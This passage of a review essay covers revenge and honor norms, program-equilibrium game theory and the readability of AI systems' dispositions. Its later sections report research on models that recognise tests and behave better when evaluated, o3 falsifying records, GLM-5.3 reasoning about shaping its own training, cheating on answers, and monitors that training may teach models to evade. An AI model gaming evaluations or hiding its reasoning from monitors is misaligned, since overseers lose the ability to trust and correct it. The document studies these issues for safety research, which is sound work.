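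This is close to the enforcer model, in which nobody has to recognize the enforcers in advance. But in the model every enforcer punishes every defector, whereas in Maine one person can act for the whole group. This makes the total burden of punishing much smaller, though each fisherman still does better if someone else takes the risk. The lobster catch had shown no trend for 25 years when Sethi and Somanathan wrote, which suggests the arrangement was sustainable.

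In the Bahia region of Brazil, John Cordell and Margaret McKean found an unwritten system of rights to fishing grounds. If a fisherman breaks its rules, others may shun him or sabotage his equipment. Shunning requires many people to take part openly, though each gives up little by doing so, while one person can commit sabotage in secret, as in Maine. Cordell and McKean thought that these ethical codes bound people's consciences more strongly than any government regulation could. If so, guilt may prevent most violations without the need for punishment.

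Some Himalayan villages protect their common forests and pastures through customs backed only by neighbors' disapproval, while others have government-recognized councils that appoint watchmen. Everyone can know who the watchman is, but he doesn't need a vengeful temper, because catching offenders is his job. Appointing a watchman partly solves the enforcers' problem by making punishment somebody's duty.

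In all three places, people can be deterred without knowing which individuals are vengeful, as long as they expect someone to notice an offense and respond.

### Rival explanations of honor norms

The field data show where revenge norms occur but not whether visible dispositions caused them. The herding studies did not measure whether thieves could recognize vengeful people, or whether vengeful herders kept more animals or raised more children than forgiving ones. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could have caused both herding and conflict. In *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?*, Linquist describes several other ways honor norms could have arisen or survived.

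Honor norms seem to be more common among herders than among farmers. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton studied four East African peoples, each with both herding and farming communities, and found the herders more aggressive and self-reliant. Uskul and Cross describe a comparison of 18 small-scale societies in which insults, fights and duels were more common among herders. This pattern is evidence against runaway transmission, in which people keep passing norms on even though they do nothing for anyone's fitness. Norms that spread regardless of their effects should be equally common in both groups. Honor norms can still be harmful. Linquist quotes a report that a third of the prisoners in Maroua, a provincial capital in Cameroon, had stabbed someone to death for insulting their mother.

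Cultural inertia better explains why honor norms persist. Norms that once protected herds may survive because parents teach them and neighbors enforce them. In the surveys that Cohen and colleagues describe, southern white men were more likely to consider someone "not much of a man" if he didn't fight a person who had insulted him. Fighting can then be in a man's interest even where the police would protect his property, because he would lose status by refusing, as members of Friedman and Singh's groups do when they don't take revenge.

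Employers can also help keep the norms alive. In *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen sent companies across the United States letters from invented job applicants who said they had killed someone in a conflict over honor. Southern and western companies replied with more understanding than northern ones.

Inertia complicates the global evidence, although it doesn't explain how the norms began. Neighboring peoples may have inherited both herding and norms of revenge from the same ancestors, so thousands of language groups could amount to far fewer independent cases. The sample of 60 societies is small, but its compilers chose societies that were independent of each other.

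The psychologist Todd Shackelford has proposed that humans have an innate mechanism for protecting their reputations, which makes them quicker to fight where a bad reputation would lose them resources. If so, people's behavior should change soon after their circumstances do. In the South, this readiness to fight has declined slowly over two centuries, which suggests that upbringing and social pressure matter too.

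Linquist favors a fourth explanation, cultural niche construction, in which a group's customs change the conditions its members must adapt to. For example, once most herders answer insults with violence, a man who lets an insult pass may stand out as an easy target. His neighbors' customs then give him a reason to fight, in addition to the vulnerability of his herd.

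## Game theory of agents that can read each other's code

Game theorists use *program games* to study agents that can read each other's code. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. The code determines what the program will do, so players don't have to guess how an opponent would respond, as herders and fishermen must in a quarrel with a neighbor. Any player can therefore make a credible threat, whether or not they would enjoy revenge.

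### Cooperation by matching code

*Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), explains the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. Each player can either defect, which gives them $1, or cooperate, which gives the other player $3.

| Your payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| You defect | $4 | $1 |

Defecting always brings a player $1 more than cooperating, so two self-interested players defect and get $1 each. Suppose instead that both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs cooperate, and each player gets $3. A player who submitted any other program would face one that defects, and would get at most $1. Neither player can gain by switching, so this pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*. The players can cooperate this way although they meet only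 once and need no reputation.

### What threats in code can enforce

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved a much more general result, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Any payoffs that the players could produce by acting independently can arise in a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what that player could still get if the others did whatever hurt that player most.

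The proof extends the matching trick. Each program checks whether the other players submitted the programs specified in the arrangement. If they did, it plays its assigned strategy. If one player submitted a different program, the remaining programs punish that player as severely as they can.

In the dilemma above, each player can guarantee themselves only $1, so very unequal arrangements are possible. One program could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 40% of the time. The first player then averages $1.20 and the second $3.60. The first player can't do better by switching programs, because the second program always defects against unfamiliar code.

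Threats can also sustain outcomes that are bad for everyone. Suppose the two people on Alger's lake fish through programs, which can choose any whole-number effort up to 20. Two materialists would each choose 4 and get a fitness of 16. But both might submit a program that fishes with an effort of 6 beside a copy of itself and 20 beside anything else. They get only 6 each, yet neither can gain by switching, because nobody can get more than 0 beside someone fishing at 20. Even if the other person stopped fishing altogether, carrying out the threat would leave the punisher with −200.

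Herold and Kuzmics found that when preferences are visible, hostility to outsiders can similarly preserve almost any outcome. Visible code can do this without the hostility. Both theorems show which outcomes can last, but neither gives a reason to expect the good ones.

### Programs that predict behavior

Exact matching fails if the players write their programs separately. Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program would prevent a match, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". In an early tournament, many programs instead searched the other program's code for particular words. Oesterheld thinks the winner was a mimic that contained such words but defected anyway.

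A sturdier program tries to prove what the other will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach using provability logic, and Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) continued it in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. One of their programs, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. No program can exploit DupocBot, because a valid proof is never wrong about what the other program will do.

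Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Roughly, the theorem says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here, the system can prove that the copies would cooperate if there were a proof that they cooperate, so it can prove that they cooperate.

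The same logic can produce defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other because a proof that they defect would make them do so, even though the rule sounds more generous. Critch and colleagues give other examples of designs that do the opposite of what one might expect.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must act in opposite ways. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

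Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that runs the other program instead of looking for a proof. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it, and does the same. If the other program also runs simulations, each simulation can start another, but the chain ends as soon as one program cooperates without simulating. With a 5% chance of this at each step, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

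A player who always defects can exploit this program slightly, averaging $1.15 instead of $1, because the program cooperates 5% of the time whatever the other player does. But that is still less than the $3 a player gets by always cooperating.

Simulation gets harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others 95% of the time, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by letting all the programs read the same random numbers, so that they all stop at the same point. Their programs can then support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the guaranteed minimum. The researchers also proved that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

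### Whether cooperative programs spread

Even a stable program equilibrium may not be easy to reach. Duclaux and colleagues applied the replicator dynamics to a prisoner's dilemma with eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and DupocBot. When the programs could read each other fully, every random starting mix they tried ended in full cooperation. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% of the starting mixes did.

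DupocBot doesn't need a critical mass to spread, because it cooperates with other DupocBots and defects against programs that always defect, a kind of secret handshake. Unlike an avenger, it loses no fitness by punishing.

Once everyone cooperates, programs that always cooperate do as well as DupocBot, just as doves do among retaliators. Most simulated populations ended up as a mixture. But full cooperation still requires some conditional programs. In every fully cooperative equilibrium of the eight-program game, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

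*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies agents that learn gradually. Each agent adjusts a number, and raising it makes the agent more likely to cooperate. The other agent can read this number, and its own chance of cooperating rises by a fraction γ of the first agent's increase. In Oesterheld's dilemma, an agent that raises its chance of cooperating by one percentage point loses 1 cent on average, but gains 3γ cents from the other's response. If both start out cooperating half the time, selfish learning therefore leads toward cooperation when γ is above one-third.

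These are the direct and indirect effects that make small visible biases advantageous. But γ is fixed in that calculation. When agents also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, and started with no response, they did not reliably learn to cooperate.

### Threats without a wish for revenge

In the trust game, a materialist first mover no longer needs a vengeful temper to deter betrayal. It can submit a program that trusts the partner and punishes betrayal as harshly as an avenger with *v* = 2 would. A partner who reads this code cooperates, and both get 1. The code is a commitment device, like the bet in Schelling's house sale.

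When agents can read each other's code, materialists can make threats as credible as those of real avengers and get the same cooperation. Vengeful people therefore lose their special advantage. Materialists may even do better, because they can choose the mildest punishment that still deters betrayal and so lose less after accidents.

The first mover also doesn't need to threaten a partner whose code makes it always repay trust. Visibility helps anyone who benefits from being bound to a course of action, including people who want to make promises.

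Readable code can also help people resist threats, as visible stubbornness does in the bargaining game. But if a responder's program refuses every unfair offer and a proposer's program always makes one, both players get nothing.

### Fixed actions and the cost of complexity

Programs that ignore the other player are also a problem for the earlier models of visible preferences, in which people always respond to each other's preferences. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022), in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, let some individuals commit to a fixed action instead. Everyone can see both the preferences and the commitments.

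Their main example includes Alger's lake as a special case. When only preferences compete, the population settles on a weight of −0.2 on the other person's fitness, and everyone fishes with an effort of 4.17. Someone who always fishes at 4.17 does exactly as well in that population as its spiteful members, so selection can't remove either type. A population that always fishes at 4 can last too, but materialists do equally well in it, and no type in the enlarged model is an ESS.

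If working out a response to the other person lowers fitness very slightly, while following a fixed rule does not, people who always fish at 4.17 do better in the spiteful population and spread. But spite was useful only because others responded to it. The best effort against someone who always fishes at 4.17 is about 3.96, and repeated best responses lead toward 4. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that the only ESS is always to fish at 4, as two materialists would, however small the loss of fitness from working out a response.

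This reverses when people face many different games, because a fixed rule needs a separate action for each game, while a single level of altruism or spite can guide behavior in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations that played two games, and each extra number in a strategy lowered its fitness. When this penalty was large enough, altruism or spite usually returned. Altruism evolved when half the games rewarded it and the other half rewarded spite equally strongly. When one game strongly favored spite and the other weakly favored altruism, spite took over even if the game favoring it made up only about a tenth of encounters.

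In most of these simulations, the penalty for each extra number was 100 or 200 times the penalty for working out a response. DiGiovanni and colleagues admit that this may look unrealistic, but argue that the ability to reason may be mainly a one-time investment, while learning and recognizing the right rule for each situation is a recurring burden. They also argue that penalties for complexity can stop the secret handshake, since treating insiders and outsiders differently requires a more complex strategy.

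By similar reasoning, a general readiness to retaliate might be simpler than a separate threat for every possible wrong. The simulations did not test this, because they included altruistic and spiteful preferences but no vengeful ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that AI agents trained by trial and error might also develop preferences about each other's payoffs, because such training often favors simple strategies.

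### Choosing what to disclose

Code can reveal more than its owner wants others to know. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries disputing territory. One country doesn't know how strong the other's army is. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that their own country could then attack.

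Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. The second country would win a war 80% of the time if its army is strong and 40% if it is weak, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.7 or 0.3. If the first country thinks the army has only a 20% chance of being strong, its best offer is 0.3. A strong country refuses and they fight, which leaves the first country with 0.1 on average. Inspection could bring a strong country an offer of 0.7, but if an attack on its weak point would then take away 0.15, the strong country does better to keep inspectors out and fight.

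Conditional disclosure can prevent this war. The second country's program could reveal everything only to a program that is bound to offer a strong country 0.75 and leave the weak point alone. The first country would then get 0.25 instead of 0.1, and the second 0.75 instead of 0.7.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a version of Tennenholtz's theorem for such programs. It allows any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it without revealing their private information. Secrecy matters because otherwise a player who broke the arrangement could use what it had learned to avoid the punishment.

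### When these models apply

The code that an owner shows must be the code that runs. If an owner could show a program that punishes betrayal and secretly run one that doesn't, mimics would return. DiGiovanni and Clifton treat this as a practical obstacle, along with the risk that shared code will expose private information. To protect that information, they suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed system. If a copy tried to pass on something the other agent had not agreed to disclose, the system would delete its contents.

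A program that reads another's code must also be able to predict behavior from it. Simulation can help when the code is too complicated to prove anything about, but a program that can tell when it is in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both owners can change what their programs do without changing what the other program can observe, the only stable outcomes in which each owner submits a single program are those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. If a program is only tested from the outside and the real situation looks different from the tests, its owner can change what it does in the real situation without changing its test results.

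Partial knowledge of another player's program can be enough for cooperation if it reveals something about behavior. In one set of simulations, Duclaux and colleagues used programs that cooperate only when they assign at least an 80% probability to facing a program that merits cooperation. Everyone defected when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program the other player had submitted, but at 48% every simulated population reached full cooperation. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

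*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise in observing a first mover's choice can eliminate the advantage of committing first. For example, a partner who is certain that the first mover's code punishes betrayal will dismiss any contrary reading as an error. The first mover can then switch to harmless code without losing cooperation, so the partner has no good reason to be certain. Readings stay useful if partners know that both kinds of code are common, just as impressions stay useful in Friedman and Singh's model, where avengers and materialists persist together.

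Finally, the right players must be able to read the code. A threat in the trust game requires only that the partner can read the first mover's program, but cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma requires each program to read the other, because otherwise it can't make its cooperation conditional on the other's code. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that neural networks trained separately may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinate.

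## How well present AI systems' dispositions can be read, and what selects them

Program games assume that players can work out from code what an opponent will do. Most of today's AI agents run on large language models, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. Nobody can tell just by looking at the weights how such a model would respond to a betrayal. Researchers instead study what models write and do, and the numbers they compute as they work, called *activations*.

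### Finding traits inside a model

One way researchers can read a trait is to look for a pattern in the model's activations that goes with it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they need only describe the trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure then compares the model's average activations when it shows the trait with those when it doesn't. The difference is called a *persona vector*. Developers can monitor how strongly this pattern appears, or suppress the trait by pushing the activations in the opposite direction.

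A developer could presumably build a persona vector for vindictiveness. But vengefulness is about how an agent would act after being wronged, so a reading taken during a calm exchange might miss it.

Another method translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. This training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

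Researchers can test such tools with *auditing games*, in which they train a model to have a hidden flaw or aim and investigators try to find it. In an automated version, AI investigators that could read the translations did better than those using baseline methods, and could succeed even without the flawed model's training data.

That comparison ranks the tools, but deterrence depends on how often a reader would misjudge an ordinary model. In the trust game, avengers with *v* = 2 need readers with two-thirds accuracy. A success rate for finding planted flaws wouldn't show whether readers of AI systems can reach that level, because vengefulness that nobody planted might be harder to find.

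In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic already uses interpretability tools in its monitoring, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey's team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to more immediate safety work. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

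### Who can look

Developers can examine an AI system most closely because they have its weights, activations and training history. The agent that needs deterring, such as a rival in a negotiation, may see only what the system writes and does.

Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) considered this promising but warned that it misses some misbehavior and might not remain possible. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

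Some companies publish their models' weights, as Zhipu AI did with GLM-5.3, the subject of Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Anyone with enough computing power can examine these models' activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their translation tools for popular open models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced a public demonstration of a tool that shows which concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

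An opponent with access to another agent's weights would still need to know that the agent runs on them and what instructions its owner has added. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that such instructions strongly affected how deceptively GPT-5 behaved (*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*).

Agents that act through short programs are easier to read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

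This test shows only whether a reader can recognize a program that won't cheat a cooperator, whereas deterrence requires recognizing one that will punish a cheat.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other. After each of ten rounds, the agents could read their opponent's latest program and rewrite their own. Some agents were told to deceive where it helped, and only these put feints in their code. They did not score much higher than their opponents, so mimicry seems to have helped them little.

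### Models that behave differently when tested

With AI systems, researchers worry less about mimics that look vengeful than about models that look well behaved in tests and act worse elsewhere.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined how OpenAI's model o3 came to recognize tests during a stage of *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a reward. In tests of whether o3 behaved as its developers intended, the share of runs in which its reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage, although the training included no such tests. Earlier work had found that this awareness affected how often the model misbehaved.

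One result shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has reformed or only appears to have. In a test that pushed o3 to falsify records, it misbehaved 95.2% of the time near the end of this stage, but the released version did so only 0.7% of the time. Over the same period, the share of runs in which it reasoned about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or just not to write such thoughts down.

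However, recognizing a test does not always improve a model's behavior. In several tests, o3 kept misbehaving at high rates while reasoning more about oversight. Such reasoning also seems rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, though this counts only reasoning the model wrote down.

Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasons about how its actions might change future models. For example, it may consider that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later. Nobody had tried to prompt this reasoning, and it appeared in tests that didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman guess that it grew out of earlier reasoning about rewards and oversight.

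A model that reasons this way could behave well during training so that its goals stay unchanged, and pursue them afterward. In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, so these examples are not evidence of a hidden bad aim. The evolutionary models include no comparable attempt to influence selection. An avenger in the trust game may anticipate what a partner will do, but it never changes its behavior to affect which types selection will favor.

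Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model against signs of such reasoning may teach it to avoid detection. The signs would then become less informative, much as signs of preferences do when deception evolves along with the preferences.

### Whether language models punish and retaliate

Some language models punish unfairness more readily than people do. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 AI agents with 1,159 people in a game where one player divides 30 points with another. A bystander has 10 points and can give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to take away everything the divider kept.

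All four models in the study punished more often than people did. If people punished 40% of the time, for instance, the reported odds ratios would imply about 89% for o3-mini and 97% for DeepSeek-R1. The models' rate of punishment jumped at a 16–14 split and stayed about the same up to 20–10, whereas people punished more as the split became more unfair. People also punished less when they had to give up more points to do it, which generally affected the models less.

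The models were also easier to predict than people. Given the division, the price of punishing and each player's reported feelings, a statistical program predicted the models' choices with 88% to 99% accuracy and people's with 77%. An opponent that had seen many of a model's past decisions might therefore predict fairly well when it would punish, even without access to its activations.

An agent like this could deter cheating, but it would waste much of its payoff on trivial wrongs, because it punishes a 16–14 split almost as readily as a 20–10 split. However, the points in the experiment had no value to the models outside the game, so their choices may not show what they would do with an owner's money.

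This was enforcement rather than revenge, because the bystander wasn't a victim. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) looked for retaliation in Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models. In each of ten rounds, four players each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to every player for each token contributed. They could then give up one token to take three from another player.

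If the models retaliated, those that received more punishment in one round should have punished more in the next. Teo found almost no such relationship at any of the six model sizes, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. In the last round, the models contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less when punishment was possible than when it wasn't, whereas people in comparable experiments contributed about 12 tokens more. Models of some sizes mainly punished the most generous players.

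Players didn't know who had punished them, so they couldn't direct revenge at a particular offender. Teo's software also counted answers it couldn't read as zero punishment. The results therefore don't rule out retaliation by newer models, or by any model that knows who harmed it.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) tested whether punishment could sustain cooperation among agents that imitated each other. The experimenters assigned the strategies, and the agents followed them very reliably. When the language model set the punishment costs, defectors had taken over by the second round of imitation. When the experimenters set the two costs at 3 and 1, every agent abandoned the defecting strategy. Sethi and Somanathan's enforcers also need sufficiently harsh punishments.

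### What payoff selects when it is in charge

Two experiments let payoff determine which AI agents spread. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten version of a successful agent's instructions.

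In one market, an agent received 100 units for any answer but lost 500 if the answer was wrong, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, wrong answers had no penalty, but each token of text (a word or part of one) reduced the agent's balance by one unit. Agents ended up writing about half as much, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

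Accuracy fell in the second market because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes, although nothing in that market penalized accuracy itself. In a third version, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change that could be due to chance. The rewriting alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the collapse.

The agents knew nothing about the payments or the bankruptcies, so they couldn't have planned any of this. Market selection might similarly make agents either more or less retaliatory without anyone paying for retaliation, if retaliation is correlated with something customers do pay for, such as persistence in a dispute.

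Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three language models and told it to act either selfishly or for the common good. The models had written their strategies as programs in advance. Each user then compared results with a randomly chosen peer and tended to copy the peer if the peer had done better. A user with the worst possible result copied a peer with the best possible result only 73% of the time, and a user copied a peer with an equal result half the time.

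The table shows where the populations ended up. Welfare is measured from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

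In large groups, selfish instructions took over and welfare collapsed. This resembles the hidden-preference models, because the programs received only the number of others who had cooperated in the previous round and couldn't recognize or punish anyone in particular. Small groups did better in all three games. Willis and colleagues suggest that in two of them, some small groups happened to have only cooperative users, who did well enough for others to copy them. The games didn't test whether visible retaliation would have helped.

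### Selection by developers and users

Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty, the trouble of switching and everything users want besides payoff. People may choose an AI system because it writes good code, responds quickly or comes with their phone. How well it does in conflicts with other agents probably matters little to that choice.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that retaliating agents get their users 10% more from disputes, and that disputes account for 5% of what users care about. Retaliating agents then have an overall advantage of 0.5%. If nothing else affected selection, the ratio of retaliating to other agents would double in about 140 rounds. But if developers' tests also make a retaliating version 2% less likely to survive each round, the ratio halves in about 46 rounds.

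Visible vengefulness helps avengers in the trust game, but it can hurt AI agents that retaliate, because developers who see it can remove them. Retaliation would spread most easily if rival agents could learn which agents retaliate, perhaps from past disputes, while developers' tests missed it. Some developers might want their agents to retaliate, and better tests would help them select for it.

Developers also select traits within a single model during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Selection during training is closer to the evolutionary models than competition between products is, since the training reward works like fitness. But developers decide what to reward and can change it if they dislike the result.

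Traits can pass from one model to the next because developers reuse their designs. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavior developers aim for today will strongly influence later models. OpenAI, by contrast, intends its published guidelines to apply only about three months ahead. If Forethought is right, a readiness to retaliate could last for reasons unrelated to how well it works in conflicts.

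Language models can also change their behavior without being replaced. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) contrasts simple agents that copy the settings of successful neighbors with language models that discuss results and vote on a norm. The outcome among the language models depends partly on their existing tendencies and on how the experimenters word the instructions. Payoffs may also predict the models' behavior poorly. In the evolutionary baseline of *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), higher stakes favor defectors, but the language models' behavior moved in the opposite direction.

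The models' conclusions about a single encounter apply best to AI systems. A partner that wants a high payoff should cooperate with an agent it can see will punish betrayal, whether a developer or natural selection produced that agent. The incentive for mimicry also applies, because an AI system that only looks well behaved can pass a test as easily as one that is well behaved. Friedman and Singh's finding that sharper perception lowers vengefulness may not apply, because it depends on vengefulness adjusting in small steps according to payoff.

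The need for a critical mass doesn't apply to AI systems either, because a developer can give millions of agents the same disposition in one update and remove it just as quickly.

None of these experiments tests the central claim about visible vengefulness in AI systems. To test it, researchers could have language models play the trust game with real stakes for their owners, and vary only whether partners can see a reading of the first mover's readiness to retaliate. They would also need to check how often the reading was wrong and whether agents could learn to fake it.
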